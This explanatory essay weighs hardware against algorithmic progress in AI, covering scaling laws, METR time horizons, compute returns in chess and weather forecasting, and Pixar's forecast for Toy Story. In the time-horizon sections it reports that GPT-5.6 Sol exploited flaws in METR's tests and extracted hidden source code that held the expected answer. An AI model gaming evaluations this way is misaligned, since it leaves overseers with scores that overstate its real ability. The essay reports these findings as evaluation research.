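None of these machines dates from Pong's decade, but Physically Based Rendering gives a price for a 1970s computer that allows a rough estimate. Suppose a machine capable of a million FLOP/s cost $300,000 and ran nonstop for seven years. It would have done 2.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have needed about 450 billion such machines. They would have cost 1.4 × 10¹⁷ dollars, before electricity and without adjusting for inflation. The same run on H100s costs about a billion times less. Computing has therefore become roughly a billion times cheaper since Pong, though this estimate could easily be off by a factor of several.

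### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Researchers can look up a chip's speed and price, but they have to infer algorithmic progress from how well models perform. The simplest way is to choose a level of performance and measure how much the compute needed to reach it falls over time. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, a 1.7-fold gain a year. They judged this gain similar in size to the effect of Moore's law on hardware.

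The share of progress credited to hardware depends heavily on the level of performance used to measure it. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how quickly the compute needed to classify images at various levels of accuracy was falling. It halved every 7.7 months for 60 percent accuracy and every 0.67 months for 88 percent. At the second rate, the compute needed would fall 250,000-fold in a year. A likely reason for this high rate is that models had only just reached 88 percent, and the first models to reach a new level often use more compute than they need.

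Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided choosing a level by fitting one formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured how badly each model predicted text from Wikipedia and a collection of news articles. Their starting point was a *scaling law*, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size and training data. In simplified form:

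error = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods make each weight and each word of text count for more every year. If a model from 2020 makes smaller errors than a model from 2016 with the same N and D, they attribute the difference to algorithmic progress.

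Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights (N) times the amount of training text (D), so the rates of improvement in the two add. If better methods double the effective number of weights every 24 months and the effective amount of text every 12, effective compute doubles every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

They estimated that the gain from algorithms doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold gain per year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. Over 2014 to 2023, they calculated that algorithms contributed a gain of about 22,000-fold, compared with about a million-fold from physical compute, but they found no direct example of a 22,000-fold saving in their data. They also calculated how much each factor reduced the models' errors, and concluded that compute was responsible for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement and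 algorithms for 5 to 40 percent.

A study of newer models found an even larger role for scale. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared the scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. Methods shared across the industry raised effective compute 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over threefold a year. Meanwhile, the compute of the best-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold. The researchers attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute.

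That comparison probably overstates the usual role of compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it rises only 25-fold in two years. The figure of 5,000 is so large because the best model in the study's first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had released the much larger GPT-4 in March 2023. If training compute grows fivefold a year and shared methods improve threefold a year, algorithms account for about 40 percent of the growth.

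Mertens and colleagues also found that developers differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Methods matter most for small models. The compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score on the test fell 50-fold.

Attempts to reconcile the estimates leave a wide range. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates that differ by a factor of ten. His central value is equivalent to a 2.5-fold gain a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. He puts the most emphasis on the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance, because he wants to know how much research AI systems could do on a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also reports a very wide range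 when it estimates progress directly from individual models.

Tadepalli also cites an estimate for the *time horizon*, a measure closer to practical ability. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. The estimate is that 46 percent of its growth came from algorithms and 54 percent from compute. If hardware supplied a quarter of the growth in compute, it accounts for about 13 percent of the growth in time horizons, close to its share of effective compute.

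### Do developers with better methods use more compute?

Estimates of algorithmic progress from past models can be biased because developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work. Collecting data on more models won't fix this. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that the bias can go in either direction.

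Suppose that the laboratories with the best methods also collect the most data. Their models do well for both reasons, but a formula that includes only the data attributes their whole advantage to it. The formula then overstates the value of data and understates algorithmic progress. If laboratories with poor methods instead use more data to catch up, the formula understates the value of data and attributes too much of the improvement over time to better methods.

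Whitfill simulated this with the dates and dataset sizes from the study by Ho and colleagues, setting the true rate of progress at 45 percent a year. The estimated rate was 16.5 percent when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. The exact estimates depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

To find the actual direction of the bias, he compared two estimates of β, the exponent that describes how quickly error falls with more data. Experiments that hold the method fixed give about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. The rate of algorithmic progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, so the gap suggests their rate is nine times too high. If the same correction applied to their whole result, methods would improve only 1.1-fold a year instead of 2.7-fold, and hardware would be the larger contributor.

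Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and lists selection bias as one of many possible reasons for the gap. Such a large correction is also hard to accept for AI in general, because Hernandez and Brown retrained the image models themselves and still found a 1.7-fold gain a year. But the contribution of algorithms is so uncertain that hardware could have contributed anywhere from half as much, or less, to several times as much.

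### Some methods only pay off at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They removed well-known improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of these improvements saved less than half the compute, and all of them together gave less than a tenfold gain. Adding other studies' estimates for innovations they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76-fold.

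Much of the missing gain seems to come from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. LSTMs, which most language models used before 2017, read text one piece at a time, while transformers process all the pieces of a training passage together. As compute increases, a transformer's error falls faster than an LSTM's, so the transformer's advantage grows. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the advantage was 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and 352-fold at 2023 levels.

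A better balance between model size and training data contributes another factor of 3.7, and improvements that work equally well at any scale contribute 2.6. All the factors together multiply to about 3,360, and the estimate of 22,000 is about 6.5 times larger. At a small scale of 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved about 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware that doubles every two years.

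This undermines the idea of separate shares. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares two simple models of capability, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute:

usual model: capability = A × T

extreme alternative: capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Suppose A is 100 and T is 10. In the usual model, doubling A doubles capability from 1,000 to 2,000. In the alternative, capability is 10 × 10 = 100, and doubling A leaves it unchanged, while doubling T raises it to 400. If the alternative were true, a researcher who applied the usual model would credit algorithms with gains that required more compute.

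This method's advantage rises from 7.9 to 29 within the experiments, which is good evidence that its value depends on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the case for scale dependence as conclusive. That seems too strong, because the largest networks in the experiments had 29 million weights and the figures for 2023 extrapolate the trend far beyond that size. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had too little data to test for scale dependence.

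The measured rate of progress also depends on which models are used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers that use only part of the network for each piece of text. These models appear to become 63 percent more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but they show no yearly progress when compared with ordinary transformers, because they are always twice as efficient. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, acknowledges that effective compute reduces all such differences to one number, but uses it as a helpful simplification.

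### What 33 years did for a digit reader

A small example shows how speed, methods and data work together. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. Training took three days on a Sun workstation. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network as closely as he could and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster. The original images appear to be lost, so he used shrunken digits from the MNIST collection.

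The extra speed did not make the network more accurate. Karpathy's copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original, and that difference may simply reflect the different images he used and the details he had to guess. He then added methods that researchers had developed or adopted since 1989, including a better measure of error, shifting the images slightly during training, and randomly switching off some neurons so that the network relies less on any one of them. He also tried training the network on about seven times as many images.

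| Version | Training images | Errors on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 1989 | 7,291 | 102 |
| Karpathy's copy | 7,291 | 82 |
| Copy with newer methods | 7,291 | 32 |
| Copy with more data | 50,000 | 54 |
| Copy with newer methods and more data | 50,000 | 24 |

Newer methods cut the copy's errors by 61 percent and more data cut them by 34 percent. Neither reduction came directly from better hardware, but both required more compute. The newer methods made training take about four times as long, which would have been 12 days in 1989. The run with more data showed the network about 30 times as many images in total as the original run, so it would have taken about three months on the old workstation.

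Faster computers also made it practical to test which ideas worked. Thirty experiments of 12 days each take almost a year, but only about three hours at 3,000 times the speed. Karpathy also knew which ideas had succeeded since 1989, while LeCun's team would have had to discover them and test many others that failed.

The case also fits the finding that some methods need scale. Karpathy could not get a tiny image transformer to match the old design. He noted that several other modern inventions matter only in much larger networks, and that further progress in 1989 would soon have required a bigger computer.

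In a different field, twenty years of better methods helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware. Ho and colleagues describe a test by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider of programs that search for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. Modern programs on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s on modern computers.

### Do better methods need more compute to discover?

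If researchers need powerful computers to find better methods, hardware deserves some of the credit for algorithmic progress. Like Hooker, MIT FutureTech argues that slow hardware held back ideas that already existed. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 how statistics could predict the next word of a text, and Frank Rosenblatt was discussing networks with several layers by 1962. In 1990 Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr complained that slow computers kept neural networks small. MIT FutureTech suggests that with more compute, impressive results would have come earlier and attracted more researchers and money.

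An idea that helps only large models will seem to help little, or even do harm, in a small-scale test, so a laboratory with little compute may discard it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute make such methods harder to discover as well as to use.

Some of the most important methods came from experiments that used little compute. OpenAI calculated that training the transformer in the 2017 paper that introduced it took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 15 times as much as AlexNet but only about 1/20,000 as much as the largest run that year. Adam, a widely used method for adjusting a network's weights, took less than an eighth of AlexNet's compute. These figures understate the compute needed for discovery because they leave out earlier failed attempts, but they show that a major idea doesn't always require the largest computer available.

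Economists have not settled how much research depends on compute. Tadepalli notes that published estimates range from fixed proportions, where extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute, to researchers and compute readily replacing each other. His model leaves out compute for experiments, and he warns that a shortage of it could hold back AI progress.

We can still put rough limits on hardware's share of recent growth. If none of the algorithmic progress depended on growth in compute, the share is 12 to 15 percent, as in the table based on Epoch AI's figures. If all of it did, and we credit hardware with a quarter of the growth in compute, the share rises to about 24 percent. Even the higher figure leaves out the effect of falling costs on spending. A company that would pay $105 million for a training run might well refuse to pay $12 billion for it, so some of the growth in budgets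 probably depended on computing becoming cheaper.

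## How much capability does more computing power bring?

On most measures, each tenfold increase in compute improves an AI system by about as much as the one before. The size of that gain depends on the measure. A language model with ten times the training compute predicts text only slightly better, but a chess program with ten times the compute wins about 80 percent of the points against an opponent that used to be its equal.

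### What a scaling law predicts

A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of a word. Researchers measure its errors with the *loss*. If the model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and the model's loss is the average over a long text. At a loss of 3, the model typically gives the right token a probability of e⁻³, or about 5 percent.

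Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes and found that one formula fitted their losses across about eight orders of magnitude of compute:

loss = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. Increasing the compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11 percent.

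| Training compute | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 2.67 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 2.38 | 9.2% |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 22% |

Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute, because 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰. The first step looks better in the last column, where the probability rises by 39 percent. We can't tell from either column whether the model can write a working program.

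The formula assumes developers divide extra compute sensibly between a larger model and more text. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase to enlarge the model, so a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text.

This advice was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2 for ten times the compute. They then trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of the weights (70 billion instead of 280 billion), was trained on four times the text, and did better on a wide range of tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)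 attributes the earlier mistake to extrapolating from the early stages of training, which made large models with short training look better than they were.

The revised rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per weight. Gopher and GPT-3 were trained on one or two. Many developers now go far above 20, because the rule only minimizes the loss for a given amount of training compute and ignores the compute used to run the model. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each token, so once a model has processed three times as many tokens for its users as it saw in training, running it has used as much compute as training it. For a popular product, a smaller model trained for longer uses less compute overall.

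### Compute after the first round of training

Developers now also use large amounts of compute in two ways that these formulas don't cover. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts many problems, a program checks the results, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. *Reasoning models* write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. A model that writes ten times as much text uses roughly ten times the compute each time it answers a question.

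These methods also seem to need exponentially more compute for steady gains. *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, examines a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first full reasoning model. The model's accuracy on difficult school mathematics problems rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the compute used, both for training and for answering. Ord's later essays, which *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarizes, argue that reinforcement learning gives much poorer returns than the other two uses of compute, and that most of the recent gains in reasoning came from using more compute for each answer.

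METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measured what this spending can buy, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. It used a public contest in which people try to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that human contributors spend about $2,500 of working time for each 1 percent of extra speed, a figure it considers very uncertain. Six AI models then tried to improve an already highly optimized entry, with up to $10,000 each for their own running costs and experiments. The best one increased the speed by about 1.5 percent. On small budgets the better models were cheaper than people, but none stayed cheaper beyond about $3,300.

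### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

Exponential growth in compute commonly brings steady gains outside language models too. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected decades of records from five fields and fitted a line to performance against the logarithm of compute.

| Field | Gain from ten times the compute | Data points | Share of variation that compute explains |
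|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo rating points | 31 | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo rating points | 104 | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | error falls by 0.33°F | 22 | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 5 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP only) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 33 | 85% |

In chess and weather forecasting, the structure of the problem makes each improvement take much more calculation. A chess program considers its own moves, the possible replies, the replies to those, and so on. If each player has ten possible moves at every turn, looking one move further ahead takes ten times as much calculation. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, and halving their size in each dimension takes about eight times as much. The American weather service increased its computing power almost a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. Its average error for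 three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017.

The results for proteins and oil are much weaker. Thompson and colleagues found usable compute figures for only five protein models in about 200 papers. They had planned to study four oil companies but dropped three because of sparse or implausible data. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold from 1999 to 2020, so the fitted line implies an improvement of 228 percentage points in a success rate that cannot exceed 100%. The fit offsets this gain by estimating that drilling became 14 points harder every year, or 294 points over the period. Neither estimate is very reliable, because both are so large and they almost cancel.

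The last column also overstates what compute did by itself. Programs improved over the same decades as computers, so a line fitted to compute includes some of the gains from better programs. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figure for compute implicitly includes the changes in methods needed to use it. They also mention a test suggesting that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 PC would have matched world champion Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue used vastly more computing power when it beat him a few years after 1994. Still, there is good reason to think compute causes some of the improvement. Before asking for a faster computer, for example, the weather service tests whether a forecast improves when a program runs for two hours instead of one.

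Whether progress is linear also depends on the scale. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one and a 242-point lead means odds of about four to one. If a chess program gains 242 points with every tenfold increase in compute, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent rise exponentially, multiplying by about four each time.

### Points per tenfold increase

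For modern AI, the closest counterpart to a chess rating is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Epoch AI's table lists GPT-4 (March 2023) at about 126 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) at about 162.

The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, while training compute has grown fivefold a year. Fivefold growth is 0.7 of an order of magnitude, so the score has risen about 20 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. Better methods and longer reasoning produced part of this gain, so training compute itself contributed at most 20 points. If methods improved threefold a year, effective compute grew 15-fold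 a year, and each tenfold increase in effective compute brought about 12 points.

The bound depends on whether the compute behind the newest models kept growing fivefold a year. If it grew only threefold a year, the index rose 29 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

Model families give a more direct estimate, because when a company releases several sizes of a model together, it has usually built them with much the same methods. If each size was trained on the same amount of text, training compute is proportional to the number of weights. The scores below come from the same Epoch AI table.

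| Family | Weights, smallest and largest | ECI, smallest and largest | Points per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | 7 billion, 70 billion | 98.4, 113.6 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (2024) | 0.5 billion, 32 billion | 87.3, 119.2 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 8 billion, 405 billion | 115.4, 129.0 | 8 |

All three are below 20, as they should be. They are rough, because each score has a margin of error of several points, and the Llama 2 model with 34 billion weights even scores a point lower than the one with 13 billion. Returns also shrink within a family. Tripling the weights of the smallest Qwen model added 15 points, but going from 14 billion to 32 billion added only 3, probably largely because the amount of text stayed the same. Kaplan and colleagues found that returns diminish when either model size or data stops growing.

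The number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute can also change. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year, while the frontier has improved by 14 a year since reasoning models arrived. In November 2026 METR reported a further change at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own benchmark index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in compute didn't cause this. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but considered that share very uncertain.

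If METR is right, the same growth in compute now brings about twice as much progress at Anthropic. The evidence is hard to check because Anthropic removed most of the data that METR considered most useful. The index also covers tasks that are easy to verify. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the doubling is clear only when the unreleased models are included. With public models alone, one can still argue that the rate hasn't changed apart from a single jump, which would fit Epoch AI's steady 14 points. AI research assistants also run on chips, so compute may be contributing to progress in a way that training compute figures don't include.

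### Measuring capability in hours of work

An index score has no natural meaning, so METR measures AI capability in units of human working time, called time horizons. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to show how the system's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the system's 50 percent time horizon. This measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the time the AI spends on them, since AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

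*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and suspected a faster pace since 2024. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists these values:

| Model | Released | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
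| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling every 4.7 months. But METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the doubling time could be anywhere from 3.5 to 5.6 months. The central estimates can also change. METR first put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, before METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a larger set of tasks.

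METR can locate the 50 percent point only if it has enough tasks that the system fails. Only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder, so one more success raises the success rate on the longest tasks by 20 percentage points. METR therefore labels all values above 16 hours unreliable and gave no precise figure for Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in that range.

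Cheating can matter even more. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model it had evaluated in the same way. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports a time horizon of 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving out those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust.

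In November 2026 METR extended the range of its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

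Critics doubt that we can learn much about ordinary work from the time horizon, however precisely METR measures it. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that a program scores every task, that no task involves working with anyone else, and that mistakes carry a penalty in only a few tasks. METR has acknowledged these differences and found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites internal data from OpenAI and Google that he reads as showing much shorter, more slowly growing time horizons on real research work. This objection is strongest against anyone who thinks an AI system with a 12-hour time horizon can do any 12-hour job. METR rejects that interpretation and compares its tasks to work for a new hire or a freelancer with little knowledge of the project.

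### Are these returns good or bad?

Ord considers the gains in capability from more compute poor. He points out that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as its predecessor, and that in most fields people would expect 70 times the resources to bring a clear improvement. Computer scientists usually treat a problem as intractable if each further step takes exponentially more resources. The industry halved its models' loss once by using a million times the compute. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that another halving would take a million times more compute, and that a third attempt would "probably" be "game over".

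He is right about the cost, but the factor of a million overstates the difficulty. No model can predict text perfectly, because people could often have continued a sentence in several ways. Part of the loss is permanent for this reason, and Kaplan and colleagues expected their curve to flatten before it reached zero. Only the removable part of the loss matters for a model's ability. Suppose this part falls as data grows, with the exponent of 0.37 that Whitfill cites, and falls with the same exponent as the number of weights grows. If data and weights grow in equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, halving the removable loss takes about 40 times the compute. That is expensive, but training compute grows that much in a little over two years.

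Ord also argues that better methods don't fix the problem, since they reduce the compute needed by a constant factor and leave the steepness of the curve unchanged. A single reduction would soon be used up, but if developers cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3 every year, the reductions compound just as hardware growth does. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) makes the related point that the compute in a scaling law is an abstract amount of work, so the practical burden also depends on how efficiently developers can do that work.

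Optimists argue that small reductions in error can bring large practical gains, because for many tasks a system is of little use until it can do the whole task. According to Epoch AI, a core feature of AI progress is that exponentially larger inputs can bring large advances. Ord accepts that this is possible. He notes that revenue could rise much faster than technical scores, and that a company might earn enough from each model to pay for the next.

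Time horizons support this view. They grew 180-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, while training compute would have grown about 100-fold at its usual rate. But small reductions in loss alone can't explain that growth. If each step of a task fails independently with probability p, the system completes half of the tasks that are about 0.69/p steps long. If p fell in proportion to the loss in Kaplan's formula, 100 times the compute would increase that length by only 26 percent. The failure rate per step must therefore have fallen far more than the loss did. Reinforcement learning and better tools probably account for much of the difference. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus thinks many of the recent gains come more from tools such as code interpreters than from larger models.

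Chess offers a test of both views, because programs have gone from almost no points against the best human to almost all of them. In 1967 the program MacHack IV managed one draw and four losses against an amateur. The best program of 2021 had a rating 665 points above the highest that any human has reached, which corresponds to an expected score of about 98 percent, although the two ratings come from different lists. At 242 points per tenfold increase in compute, a program's expected score against a champion changes like this:

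| Compute, relative to a program equal to the champion | Expected share of the points |
|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% |
| 1/100 | 6% |
| 1/10 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 100 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 98.5% |

Ord's view fits the left column, where going from almost zero to almost full marks takes a million times the compute, and the last tenfold increase adds less than 5 percentage points. The optimistic view fits the middle of the right column, where a hundredfold increase turns a program that usually loses into one that usually wins. The program's rating rises at the same rate throughout. So when benchmark scores suddenly shoot up, or level off near 100 percent, the underlying skill may still be improving at the same rate as before.

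The later history of chess supports the optimists. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of the computers used for chess peaked around Deep Blue's matches in 1996 and 1997 and then fell. Once programs had passed the threshold that mattered, cheaper hardware and better methods provided the same ability for much less money.

The threshold depends on the task. A 50 percent success rate is useful if someone can quickly check the result and try again, as with many small programs, but useless for work that nobody checks. Marcus points out that time horizons are much shorter at 80 percent success, and that METR has no figures for 95 or 99 percent. METR explains that measuring time horizons at 99 percent success would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

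### What compute cannot supply

A developer with unlimited chips would still need data. Kaplan and colleagues trained on about 23 billion tokens. According to their formula, no model trained on that much text, however large, could get its loss below about 2.1. Under the revised recipe, text has to grow with the square root of compute, so if compute grows fivefold every year, text has to grow about 2.2-fold every year. Models can generate some of their own training data in areas such as mathematics, where a program can check the answers and keep the correct ones.

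Many kinds of work lack a goal that is easy to measure. Thompson and colleagues could study chess, weather and drilling because a game has a winner, a thermometer shows the temperature, and a well either produces oil or does not. Reinforcement learning depends on similar checks, so it has helped most with programming and mathematics and is harder to use for work such as planning research.

METR's November update included two tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked AI models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, and later models may do better, but more compute would not give developers an automatic way to tell a useful test from a useless one.

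Even a goal that a program can measure may differ from what the developer wants. On one of METR's tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. It could have used that answer to earn full marks without solving the problem. More compute may make a system better at the task or at finding such shortcuts, and developers can't tell which from the score alone.

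## Have forecasts based on hardware trends come true?

Forecasts of hardware costs have been fairly accurate. Forecasts of when AI would match people are harder to judge, because most of their dates have not arrived and all of them depend on an estimate of how much compute the task needs, which nobody has been able to check. The clearest success comes from animated film, where the forecasters could work out from experience how much compute they would need.

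### Pixar's five-year forecast

In the 1970s, Alvy Ray Smith and Ed Catmull both wanted to make the first film animated entirely by computer. Smith recalls in IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A With Alvy Ray Smith, Cofounder of Pixar* that when they founded Pixar in 1986, computers were about five years away from being fast enough for a feature film. Pixar released *Toy Story* in 1995.

Smith (1998), in *The Stuff of Dreams*, gives his own version of Moore's law for estimating such waits, in which "everything good about computers" improves tenfold every five years, the same rate as doubling every 18 months. By this rule, a five-year wait means that the computers of 1986 were ten times too slow for their price.

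The other half of the calculation is the amount of work in a film:

time to render the film = frames × hours per frame ÷ number of machines

Catmull calculated that a feature would need 130,000 frames, according to Low End Mac's *CGI Story*. That is 90 minutes at the usual 24 frames a second. Rendering them all in a year would allow four minutes per frame on one machine, or 6.7 hours on a hundred machines. The real film was close to the hundred-machine case, with 114,000 frames that took an average of seven hours each on 117 machines. Suppose, as an invented figure, that a good enough frame took 70 hours on an affordable machine in 1986. Pixar would then have needed machines ten times as fast, which would have arrived in 1991 according to Smith's rule.

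The founders could estimate the hours per frame because they had already made short pieces. In 1982 their group, then part of George Lucas's film company, produced a one-minute shot of 1,440 frames for *Star Trek II*. A feature was about 90 times as long and needed mostly the same steps. Smith also said in *Oral History of Alvy Ray Smith* (Spicer, 2010) that he had learned the whole process of making an animated film from traditional animators, decades before computers could do it.

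Whether the forecast was exactly right depends on what "fast enough" meant. By 1991, five years after 1986, Disney had approached Pixar about *Toy Story*. But Pixar did not finish rendering the film until about four years later, on faster machines than those of 1991. Smith also gave this account more than thirty years later, when he knew the outcome. Investors at the time were not convinced, and the founders met about 45 venture capitalists and ten companies before Steve Jobs agreed to fund Pixar.

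Other people relied on the same trend and got the date badly wrong. Alexander Schure, who funded the laboratory on Long Island, expected computers would soon let him fire his animators. Smith told Spicer that Schure had the right idea 20 or 30 years too early. When the filmmaker Ed Emshwiller proposed a 90-minute computer film, the laboratory's staff laughed and said he would be lucky to get a minute and a half in six months. Closing that 60-fold gap would take about nine years at Smith's rate, and the film would still have looked like computer graphics of the 1970s.

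Pixar's founders wanted much better pictures than that. Catmull told Communications of the ACM that he and two colleagues set a goal of 80 million tiny polygons per image, when the state of the art was about 40,000. At Smith's rate, faster hardware alone would have taken more than 16 years to close this 2,000-fold gap. Catmull says they chose a ridiculously high goal to force themselves to think differently, and it led them to *stochastic sampling*, which takes samples at random points instead of on a regular grid so that errors look like fine grain instead of jagged edges. The forecast came true partly because the forecasters improved the method while hardware was getting faster.

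The trend also ruined Pixar's first business. To earn money in the meantime, the company sold the Pixar Image Computer, which had separate processors for red, green, blue and transparency. Ordinary workstations from Sun and Silicon Graphics soon became fast enough to do the same work, so customers no longer had a reason to buy Pixar's machine.

Smith tested his rule on the price of graphics hardware. In the 1970s Schure had paid about a million dollars, in 1998 money, for equipment that could store one full-color video picture. The rule predicts a 10,000-fold fall over twenty years, to $100, and Smith found that a graphics card did cost about that much. The test slightly favors the rule. Smith told Spicer that the first unit cost $80,000 in 1975 and further ones $60,000 each. Storing a full-color picture took three units, which together cost about $600,000 in 1998 money. A fall from $600,000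 to $100 in 23 years is a tenfold improvement every six years, slightly slower than the rule's tenfold every five.

After 1998 the rule became much too optimistic. Smith mentioned that progress might slow to a tenfold improvement every 6.5 years but chose to ignore this. In Epoch AI's data on GPUs from 2006 to 2021, a tenfold improvement took 8.2 years. An error of this size matters little over a short period. If Pixar needed one more tenfold improvement, the slower rate would have delayed it by about three years, but a forecast that needs six of them would be off by 19 years.

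### Forecasts based on the speed of the brain

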